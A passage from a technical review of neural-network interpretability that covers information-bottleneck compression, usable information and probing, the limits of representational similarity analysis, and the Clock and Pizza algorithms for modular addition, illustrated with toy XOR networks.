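The output layer went through fitting and compression with both activation functions. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. So the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported can occur without any binning error, but it isn't general, as Saxe and colleagues argued. Architecture matters too. In a ReLU network that passed images of digits through a layer of two units, small compression phases appeared in hidden layers, but accuracy reached only about 90 percent. Wider networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy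 and lost so little information that their information planes showed almost no detail.

### Newer results, including language models

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, made the link between compression and clustering precise. Let Z be a network's final representation plus a little noise of variance σ². They prove that

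I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

The left side is the information about the input that doesn't help identify the label. V is the average squared distance between a representation and its class mean, after rescaling. As the representations in each class get closer together, V shrinks, and the surplus information must eventually shrink too. This can happen long after the network fits its training data, and the delay depends on how strongly training pulls the weights toward zero. Tighter classes also lower an upper bound on the error rate for new data, which offers an explanation of *grokking*, a sudden improvement on new examples long after training performance has leveled off. But the bound grows without limit as the noise gets smaller, so its value still depends on a choice of noise that isn't part of the original network.

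Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested five activation functions and found standard compression only with tanh. They proposed replacing the horizontal axis with a measure based on *synergy*, the information that inputs provide only in combination. Their example is XOR, where each input bit alone gives 0 bits of information about the answer but the two together give 1. With this measure, they found compression for all five functions, but because it is a different quantity, the result doesn't support the original claim. They also compute it from a network's inputs, predictions and labels, so it must be the same for A, B, C and D.

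Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Learning is Forgetting*, following the OLMo2 language models through training. Using text from the web, they measured the models' information about the current and following tokens, or about short runs of them. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters went through an expansion phase and then a long compression phase. The model with 1 billion expanded but compressed little afterwards. Across 47 finished models, those with a higher ratio of information about the next token to information about the current one tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

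A theorem about the same kind of model seems to contradict this. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard text-generating transformer almost surely gives every possible prompt a different final activation vector. They assume smooth activation functions and random initial weights, and show that any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves the property. The proof doesn't cover models with deliberately coarse rounding. They also made billions of comparisons on six real models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

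They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position. It tries possible tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activations, then moves on to the next. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from activations to a model's output probabilities, which would mean that the probabilities alone determine the full prompt.

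If different prompts always have different vectors, the true information those vectors carry about the prompt, any token in it, and the next token is the same before and after training. The model would therefore stay at a single point on an information plane plotted with the true values.

I think the two results are compatible, because Conklin and colleagues don't measure the true quantity and don't claim to. Their estimator rescales each activation vector to the same length and softly assigns it to a set of random directions, so vectors that point almost the same way count as almost the same. As in the earlier dispute, a fall in the estimate is best read as a change in how the activations are arranged. The estimate can still be a useful summary of a model, as its correlation with benchmarks suggests. Conklin and colleagues also found that models from different families end up close to the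 same point in the plane, but we can't infer from this that the models compute in the same way, just as we couldn't for A and B.

### Usable information

The data-processing inequality also complicates probing. A language model computes its representation R from a sentence S, so R can't contain more information than S about any property of the sentence, such as its grammatical structure. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) restates a 2020 argument that the two amounts are equal for representations like BERT's. If so, BERT encodes exactly as many bits about syntax as the raw text contains. Like Hewitt and Liang's point about powerful probes, this means that probing only makes sense with some limit on the probe.

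Xu and colleagues supplied a measure with such a limit in 2020. Their *V-information*, or usable information, is the amount that a chosen family V of predictors can extract:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average of −log2 q(y | r) that any predictor q in the family can reach, and H_V(Y) is the same for predictors that don't see R. If the family includes the true conditional probabilities, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it can only be the same or lower.

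For XOR, let V be the linear probes that turn a weighted sum into a probability. On the code (x1, x2), the best probe gives every input a 50 percent chance, because being more confident would hurt its score on some inputs at least as much as it helped on others. It therefore extracts 0 bits. A linear probe can still reach 75 percent accuracy, but accuracy doesn't depend on how confident the probe is when it gets the fourth input wrong. Linear probes extract the full bit from the code (x1, XOR) and from the hidden layers of all four networks. The hidden layer's computation therefore raises usable information from 0 bits to 1, while mutual information about the answer stays at 1 bit throughout.

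*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point for datasets. Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, but for an observer with limited power, computation can create information. Recovering prompts from activations is a practical example of the difference between these observers. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the activations are consistent with only one prompt, but it is difficult to compute that prompt efficiently.

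In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) applied a measure of this type to nine image classifiers. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the layer's input from its output, one small patch at a time. In seven of the networks, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all of the input's variation in the first layer and between 10 and 40 percent in the last. Larger decoders recovered more from the layers that compress heavily, so these figures are lower bounds on what the layers retain. They also need to be compared with figures for random weights, because a layer with far fewer outputs than inputs will lose a lot whatever it has learned. The effect of training varied between architectures.

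### What better estimators can fix

Much of the trouble with information measures comes from estimation. Results can depend on the number of bins, and Lorenzen and colleagues found that 30 bins were so coarse for the ReLU network that the estimates violated the data-processing inequality. The number of samples needed also grows very quickly with the size of a layer. Goldfeld and colleagues would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 10 percent of the range in one of their plots, so they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. Better estimators help with these problems, as do networks that allow exact counting.

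The information values for the XOR networks have no estimation error, but they still don't identify the networks' mechanisms. The amount of information in a layer doesn't determine which inputs it merges, and neither mutual information nor V-information takes into account the output weights that distinguish C from D.

Pimentel and colleagues came close to including the mechanism by choosing V to match a real component. They built a probe with the same structure as an attention head, the only component that can compare words, and trained it to predict each sentence's syntax tree, which records which words depend on which. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. Their probe extracted 28.0 of those bits from BERT's seventh layer, and far fewer from an untrained model. An attention head could therefore get most of the tree from its input. But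 none of BERT's own attention heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled the trees. Each head might still use part of the tree, so Pimentel and colleagues left open whether BERT uses this information.

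## Similar representations with different computations, and the reverse

Probes and information measures describe one network at a time. Researchers also want to know whether two networks work alike, or whether a network resembles a brain, and they usually compare representations to find out. They can't do this unit by unit, because the networks may have different numbers of units, and the same unit can have unrelated roles in two training runs. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a method, now known as RSA, that doesn't require matching units.

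### Comparing distances instead of units

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain how representational similarity analysis works. A researcher records a network's activation vector for each input in a chosen set, measures the distance between every pair of vectors, and puts the distances in a matrix with a row and a column for each input. The researcher does the same for a second network, using the same inputs, and then correlates the corresponding entries of the two matrices. The matrices are the same size even if the networks have different numbers of units. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances.

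These are the straight-line distances between hidden-layer activations in the XOR networks:

| Pair of inputs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Networks A and B both compute XOR, but the pair of inputs that is farthest apart in A is the closest in B, and vice versa. The rank correlation between their matrices is −1, the lowest possible value. If we change A's output unit so that it reads only the OR unit, the new network computes OR instead of XOR, but its hidden layer is the same, so its matrix correlates perfectly with A's. By this measure, A is more similar to a network that computes a different function than to B, which computes the same one.

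C and D have identical matrices, as they must. (Their distances are all equal, so the correlation isn't even defined.)

Another common method, used in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), fits a linear regression that predicts one network's activations from the other's and uses the share of variance it explains, R², as the similarity score. The best regression from A's hidden layer explains a third of the variance in B's. The best regression from C's hidden layer explains all of the variance in both A's and B's, because C has copies of all their hidden units. But C uses only A's method to compute its output.

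A third popular score, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares matrices of similarities rather than distances. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* shows that CKA and some related scores measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. A high score is therefore evidence about what information linear probes could recover from the two layers, but not about what information either network uses.

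### A feature that the network computes but RSA barely registers

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two separate questions about a string of 32 bits. The easy question was whether one particular bit was 1. The hard question was whether the sum of four other bits was odd, which is XOR extended to four inputs. The remaining bits were noise. The networks learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

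The researchers then measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each answer. They used the reverse of a probe, a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predicted activations) / (total variance of the activations)

In one such network, described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent. Both features were equally available to the output units, which computed them from this layer with simple weighted sums and made no errors.

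The small share of variance was also enough to control the output. Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of the difference. They could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without affecting its answer about the other feature. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller change because its two sets of predicted activations were closer together.

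Many methods treat variance as a sign of importance. *Principal component analysis*, for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy question, but it was no better than chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

The same thing happens in RSA, because a feature that moves the activations a long way has a large effect on the distances between them. Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both the easy and the hard task with networks trained on only one. It looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones, so someone relying on RSA could easily conclude that it had never learned the hard task. The hard-only networks did not look particularly similar even to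 each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same input bits than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the two-task network has a high RSA score with the easy-only networks because it does share a computation with them. But the score doesn't show that they share all their computations.

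#### Where the imbalance comes from

Learning order partly explains this. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were getting better at the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap between the two features' shares narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

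The other part is that a nonlinear feature has several encodings that are not linearly equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with the two ways networks A and B compute XOR. The natural encodings of a single input bit, by contrast, are all linear transformations of one another.

In all four XOR networks, the answer explains only a third of the variance in the hidden layer, although the output unit recovers it from that layer without error. The rest comes from the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1) in A, and between (0, 1) and (1, 0) in B. So when two networks learn the same hard task, most of their activity may reflect different by-products of computing it.

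To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from every possible pattern of the relevant input bits instead of from the answer alone. This covers any encoding of the hard feature that doesn't mix in other inputs. A large gap remained when the networks learned both features at once, but it vanished when they learned the hard one first. The analysis requires already knowing which inputs matter, which we rarely do for a brain or a language model.

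Other details of training had similar effects. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, and transformers represented features more strongly when those features came earlier in the output. But the imbalance doesn't always favor easy features. In one experiment with images of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks favored color, while networks with skip connections favored shape, although both types learned color faster. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to a network whose features are unknown.

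### How much freedom the function leaves

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how far a network's function determines its representation, for networks simple enough to allow this. Their *linear networks* have a hidden layer but no activation function. For an input x, the hidden representation is h = W1x and the output is

ŷ = W2 W1 x

The output depends only on the product of the two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ without changing the product, but every hidden vector h becomes Qh. If Q is a rotation, the distances between hidden vectors stay the same, so RSA shows no difference. If Q stretches some directions more than others, the distances can change even though the outputs don't.

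The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights cancel or ignore it. Braun and colleagues divided the solutions that fit the training data as well as possible into four types. In this table, the size of a matrix means the sum of its squared entries:

| Type of solution | What it minimizes besides training error | Similarities between hidden vectors |
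|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W2W1 | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and of W2 | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W1 and of W2 | Fixed by the training data |

The freedom in the first two rows is very large. For a task in which a network learned where items belonged in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant.

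They then moved networks at random through each set of solutions, changing the weights without changing the outputs on the training data. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden layer soon stopped working. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but a minimum-weight solution and a minimum-representation solution for the same function still didn't match perfectly.

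Linear regression did little better. R² was slightly higher on average for networks with the same function, but it depended mostly on which types of solution the networks used. Representations with a lot of irrelevant information predicted those with less of it well, just as C's hidden layer predicts both A's and B's, but the reverse predictions were poor.

#### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

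One might expect a need for robustness to rule out the stranger solutions. Whether it does depends on where the noise is. If the inputs have random noise of variance σ², the expected error rises by

(σ² / 2) × ‖W2W1‖²

where ‖·‖² is the size of a matrix as defined above. This again depends only on the product. Robustness to input noise therefore selects least-squares solutions, whose representations are still almost arbitrary.

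If the noise is in the weights, and suitably scaled, the part of the expected error that depends on the solution is proportional to

‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖²

where X contains the training inputs. Only the minimum-representation solutions make this as small as possible, and they all have the same similarity matrix.

A network with one hidden unit shows why noise in the input and noise in the weights have different effects. Let its weights be a and b, with ab = 1. Noise in the input reaches the output at the same strength whatever a is. But the network multiplies any error in b by a, and any error in a by b, so the expected squared error grows with a² + b². That sum is 2 if both weights are 1, and just over 100 if a is 10 and b is 0.1.

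Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the representation either. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include ones with almost arbitrary representations.

They found similar behavior in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. Adding hidden units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero changes such a network's representation but not its function. We could turn network A into C this way. The enlarged networks were just as accurate, but noise in the weights harmed them more because it gave the zero weights small values, which let irrelevant activations reach the output. Noise did less damage when units were instead duplicated and their outgoing weights halved, since some of it averaged out.

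#### The same code at a different angle

RSA can also find a difference between representations that encode the input using the same scheme. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

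Suppose the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Inputs at 0 and 90 degrees then activate one unit each, a different one for each input, so the similarity of the two activation vectors (their dot product) is 0. If we turn all four preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two units, one of which they share, and the similarity rises to 0.5. In general, turning them by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees gives a similarity of sin φ cos φ.

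A suitably adjusted linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in every case. The choice of angle matters only if the task gives some directions a special role. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained to encode images, where nobody had built in the circle.

### Decoding alignment and encoding alignment

RSA treats each input as a point whose coordinates are the activations of all the units. One can instead treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to all the inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) uses this second view to separate two kinds of agreement between networks. Networks have *decoding alignment* if the same information is similarly easy to read from them, and *encoding alignment* if their units are organized alike. They would lack encoding alignment if, for instance,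 the units formed distinct groups of specialists in one network and a gradual continuum in another.

Bertram and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, some of them with an extra objective that pulled together the response profiles of units that preferred the same digit. Both kinds were about 98 percent accurate. They then compared each kind with the ordinary networks, using 20 training runs of each:

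| Score relative to ordinary networks | Ordinary | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The clustered networks relied on more separate sets of units for different digits. They were somewhat less accurate on heavily blurred images (28.2 versus 31.8 percent), so networks that RSA and CKA did not distinguish still behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs. The extra objective changed several things at once, including how sharply the units responded and how they were connected, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible. Bertram and colleagues haven't yet validated their measure of unit organization against known circuits, and they don't claim that it identifies mechanisms.

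They next asked how many units are needed for a high score. In recordings from 1,139 neurons in the mouse retina and 630 in the visual cortex, a well-chosen 5 percent of the neurons came close to the full population's scores. For RSA and CKA, even a random 5 percent was enough. This isn't very surprising, because a random sample of many neurons gives a good estimate of the average distances between inputs.

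The stronger evidence comes from deliberately unrepresentative groups of neurons, which Bertram and colleagues picked from a few small neighborhoods of similar responses. In the retina, this leaves out most of the known cell types. The correlation-based scores still stayed close to their maximum in nearly every dataset. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier sometimes fell, in one dataset from 0.80 to 0.20. A high score between a model and a brain area could therefore reflect a small, unusual group of units, while most of the others do something else.

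*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) tested the scores more directly by adjusting data step by step to maximize them. The resulting high-scoring data did not always encode task-relevant information the way the neural recordings did, and this problem was especially severe for CKA.

### Computing on values that nobody can read

In the examples so far, someone who knew what to look for could have found the relevant values with a simple probe. Lampinen and colleagues show that this is not guaranteed, using the example of *homomorphic encryption*, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it.

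A toy version can compute XOR. Choose two random bits k1 and k2 as secret keys, and encrypt the inputs as e1 = x1 XOR k1 and e2 = x2 XOR k2. A machine that receives only e1 and e2 can compute

e1 XOR e2 = (x1 XOR x2) XOR (k1 XOR k2)

Anyone with the keys can remove the last term and read the answer. With new keys for every input, e1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x1 is, and the same goes for e2 and the result. So no probe on the machine's values, however powerful, could do better than chance at predicting x1, x2 or their XOR. But flipping e1 would flip the decrypted answer, so an intervention could show that the machine uses e1 even though no probe can recover x1 from it.

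Fully homomorphic encryption schemes support both addition and multiplication, which are enough to build any arithmetic computation. Each step produces an encrypted version of the corresponding value in the ordinary computation. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026), which describes Google's tool for creating such programs, explains that whoever runs the program learns nothing about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values unless someone has broken the cryptography.

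According to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026), the Belgian company Belfort released a system in November 2026 that runs Llama 3.1 8B with its original weights and all 32 layers under encryption. The same model can therefore carry out the same sequence of steps whether or not a probe can read its activations.

The drawback is that Bel-0 is slow. It produces about two tokens a second on eight high-end processors, roughly 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) had described earlier systems as "far from practical deployment". Hardware is improving quickly, and The Stack reports that a chip Intel demonstrated in March 2026 does encrypted computation about 5,000 times faster than the company's best general-purpose processors.

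Even if homomorphic encryption took less computation, an ordinary network would not be much more likely to learn to encrypt its own activations. Training rewards correct outputs, not secrecy, and a network that used most of its units for encryption would have fewer left for the task. It would also have to decrypt the result itself. A classifier's output units usually take weighted sums of the last hidden layer, so a linear probe must be able to read the answer there. Homomorphic encryption proves that computation doesn't require readable representations, but it is poor evidence that trained networks lack them.

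### Why representations often match anyway

Independently trained networks often learn similar representations, and some of these representations resemble recordings from brains. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is simply because all these systems learn the same easy features, which dominate the similarity scores.

*Dogs aren't Cars* supports a version of this for image models. When the test images cover many categories, any competent classifier separates them, and this alone produces a high CKA score. The lowest-capacity models matched most closely, perhaps because they could not represent anything beyond the categories. When the test images showed only different dog breeds, the shared categories no longer raised the score, and differences between the models became visible.

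But there are also reasons to expect real agreement. Lampinen and colleagues note that some solutions are more efficient to compute than others, and that training reaches some more easily. The results of Braun and colleagues on noisy weights give an example, because a network that must tolerate small errors in its weights has to avoid large activations that do nothing for the task. Common training methods have a similar effect because they keep weights small, and gradient descent often favors such solutions even without an explicit penalty. When Braun and colleagues trained their digit classifier from small initial weights, the similarities in its hidden layer followed the digit classes. The stranger representations, including one in which the activations formed a picture of two elephants, appeared only when the researchers searched for them.

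## Two proposed algorithms for modular addition

XOR is addition modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 wraps around to 0. Clocks use addition modulo 12, so three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Researchers often train small networks on modular addition because they understand the task completely and can concentrate on how the network does it. They have gone beyond comparing representations and written down two complete algorithms for the task, known as Clock and Pizza.

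In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder of a + b after division by 59. The researchers trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs. The network turns each number into a learned vector, its *embedding*, and passes the two embeddings through an attention layer and then a layer of ReLU units. It then gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, or *logit*, and chooses the answer with the highest one.

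They compared two models with different attention layers. In Model A, the layer always gives the two numbers equal weight, so it does little more than add their embeddings. Model B uses ordinary attention, where the weights depend on the input. Both models learned to answer every pair correctly.

Both also arranged the numbers in circles. In a suitable plane, the embedding of the number t is at

E_t = (cos wt, sin wt), with w = 2πk/59

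The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*, the number of positions between one number and the next. If k is 17, then 0 and 1 are 17 positions apart, and 7 comes right after 0 on the circle, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than 2 × 59. Each network has several circles with different frequencies. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Both models have circles, so finding a circle shows how a network represents numbers but not how it adds them.

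### The Clock algorithm

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues proposed that a transformer like Model B adds the angles of the two numbers, much as we do when we move the hand of a clock. For one circle, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the embeddings (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply their coordinates and combine the products to get the point at angle w(a + b):

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

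   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. Score each possible answer c by how well its position matches this point:

   Q(c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

The correct answer scores cos 0 = 1, and every other answer scores less. The second step requires multiplying one input by the other. An attention layer can do this because its attention weights depend on the input and multiply vectors that also depend on the input.

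On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. On the circle with frequency 17, the answer that is 7 too high is next to the correct answer and scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.62 on the circle with frequency 3 and 0.19 on the circle with frequency 44, so its total across all three circles is 0.56, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

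### The Pizza algorithm

Model A's attention layer can't multiply the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues proposed that this model instead uses the midpoint between the two embeddings, which is inside the circle rather than on it:

1. Look up the embeddings, as in Clock.
2. Average them. By the standard formulas for adding sines and cosines, the midpoint is

   (E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

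   All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, and the possible answers divide the disc into slices.

3. Double the angle. The midpoint is at half the angle of a + b, and it may be on the opposite side of the center, because the factor in front can be negative. Absolute values fix both problems. If the midpoint is (x, y), compute

   α = |x| − |y|

   β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

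Since |cos t| − |sin t| differs from cos 2t by at most 0.17, α is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b), and β is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin w(a + b).

4. Score each possible answer c:

   Q(c) = α cos wc + β sin wc ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Network B computes XOR in much the same way, with two hidden units whose activations add up to |x1 − x2|.

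For the correct answer, the Clock logit on each circle is always 1. The Pizza logit is |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which depends on the difference between the inputs. For example, 8 + 6 and 14 + 0 are both 14, but they have different Pizza logits:

| Frequency k | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 8 + 6 | Pizza, 14 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 44 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

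On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers 8 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the center, where the slices are narrow. 14 and 0 are two positions apart, so their midpoint is near the edge. A network with several circles can often compensate when a midpoint falls near the center of one of them.

With modulus 2, the circle has only two points, 1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. Clock multiplies the points for the two inputs, which gives 1 for equal bits and −1 for different ones. Pizza takes the absolute value of their average, which gives 1 for equal bits and 0 for different ones. When the bits differ, the Pizza logits for both answers are therefore 0, and a network would need something such as a constant bias toward the answer 1 to break the tie. With an odd modulus like 59, no two points are exactly opposite, so the average is never exactly 0.

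### Tests on the trained networks

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to test which algorithm each model follows. For *gradient symmetry*, they measured how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. This gives one vector of sensitivities for a and one for b, and the score is the average cosine of the angle between them. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its two vectors are identical and it scores 100 percent. For the Clock formula, the cosine is cos w(a − b), which averages to 0 over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B 33.36 percent, so Model A is very close to exact Pizza, while Model B is closer to Clock but some way from its exact form.

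Their second measure, *distance irrelevance*, uses only the logits of correct answers. It divides the typical spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference a − b by their spread among all pairs. Pizza scores 0 because its logit for the correct answer depends only on the difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. In an exact Clock network, these logits would all be equal, leaving the measure undefined, so a high score reflects variation that the Clock formula doesn't predict. When the researchers looked at single circles in Model B, they were surprised that the logits varied with the sum a + b, and they suspected that the network carries out the last step imperfectly.

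They also tried *circle isolation*, which keeps only selected circles in the embeddings. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 percent of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4 percent and Model B 100 percent. This test gives stronger evidence than the other two measures because Pizza predicts which inputs should fail after the change.

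Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's main circles and compared all of its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of their variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The Clock formula explains this much despite being the wrong one because both formulas contain the factor cos w(a + b − c). It would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in a network that followed Pizza exactly.

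Model A had three more circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Like the unused units in network C, they contributed little to the answers, and removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 percent. In principle, they could help where Pizza is weakest, because numbers that are almost opposite each other on a main circle are close together on the corresponding extra circle.

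#### Between the two models

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with a mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. But the type of attention didn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, the researchers trained a network with fully ordinary attention, eight times as wide as their standard one, that their measures classified as Pizza.

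Many networks didn't fit either description neatly. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks had embeddings the researchers counted as circular. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later traced the other shapes to plots that combined directions from circles with different frequencies. So not finding a clean circle in a particular plane doesn't show that a network has none.

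### Pizza steps with Clock outputs

Zhong and colleagues had checked that Model A's ReLU layer doubles the angle, mostly by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how such a layer does it in networks with constant attention. They found that each ReLU unit has its own preferred angle φ, and that its effect on the logits follows twice that angle. The units together approximate an integral:

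∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a + b − c)

where φ runs from −π to π. Each unit contributes a thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network they studied most closely, this sum was within 3 to 5 percent of the exact integral. They also trained 150 others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit read and wrote the same frequency, and across those 100, the approximation error was below 10 percent for 82 percent of the circles.

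The main network's logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 versus 0.86, even though its attention layer couldn't multiply the inputs. Yip and colleagues then used the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2 to isolate the part of the logits that comes from absolute values. That part fit the Pizza formula better, with an R² of 0.99 versus 0.85 for Clock.

They found that the ReLU units also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term to the logits of the form

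−cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c)

which is also the formula that Zhong and colleagues gave for Model A's extra circles. The term helps the correct answer most when the Pizza factor is close to zero. Suppose we add it with half the weight of the main term. At frequency 17, the logit for 8 + 6 then rises from 0.24 to 0.68, and the logit for 14 + 0 falls from 0.99 to 0.51. For all pairs, the result is between 0.5 and 0.75, so it depends much less on the difference between the inputs, as in Clock.

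Someone who compared only the network's final logits with the two formulas would therefore misidentify its algorithm. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by isolating one circle at a time, which removes the second frequency.

### One algorithm or two

The dispute over Clock and Pizza matters because it bears on the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar internal solutions. If this is true, what researchers learn from one network should help them understand others. If similar networks learned different algorithms for such a simple task, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

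McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two share no factors. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders of 3 and 10. We can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the number that has both remainders.

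We can't split 59 in this way because it is prime, but the circles allow a similar grouping. A unit with frequency 17 responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, such as 7, 14 and 21. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the correct answer is the one that scores well on every circle.

They calculated that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this pattern in networks with constant attention, with ordinary attention and with none, using moduli from single digits into the thousands. In all three types, the input to most first-layer units was close to a simple formula:

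cos(wa + φ1) + cos(wb + φ2)

The angles φ1 and φ2, called phases, differ from unit to unit. In deeper transformers, later layers also needed waves in a + b. Replacing units with the fitted formulas left accuracy at 100 percent for a wide range of training settings.

McCracken and colleagues accept that there are differences at a lower level. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Similarly, they write, a network's features may come from "very different pizza or clock circuits".

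#### The stronger claim

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and say that Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They looked at the inputs to the first ReLU layer, right after attention, where the two algorithms should differ most. At that point, Clock should already have put the sum of the angles on a circle, and Pizza should have filled a disc with midpoints.

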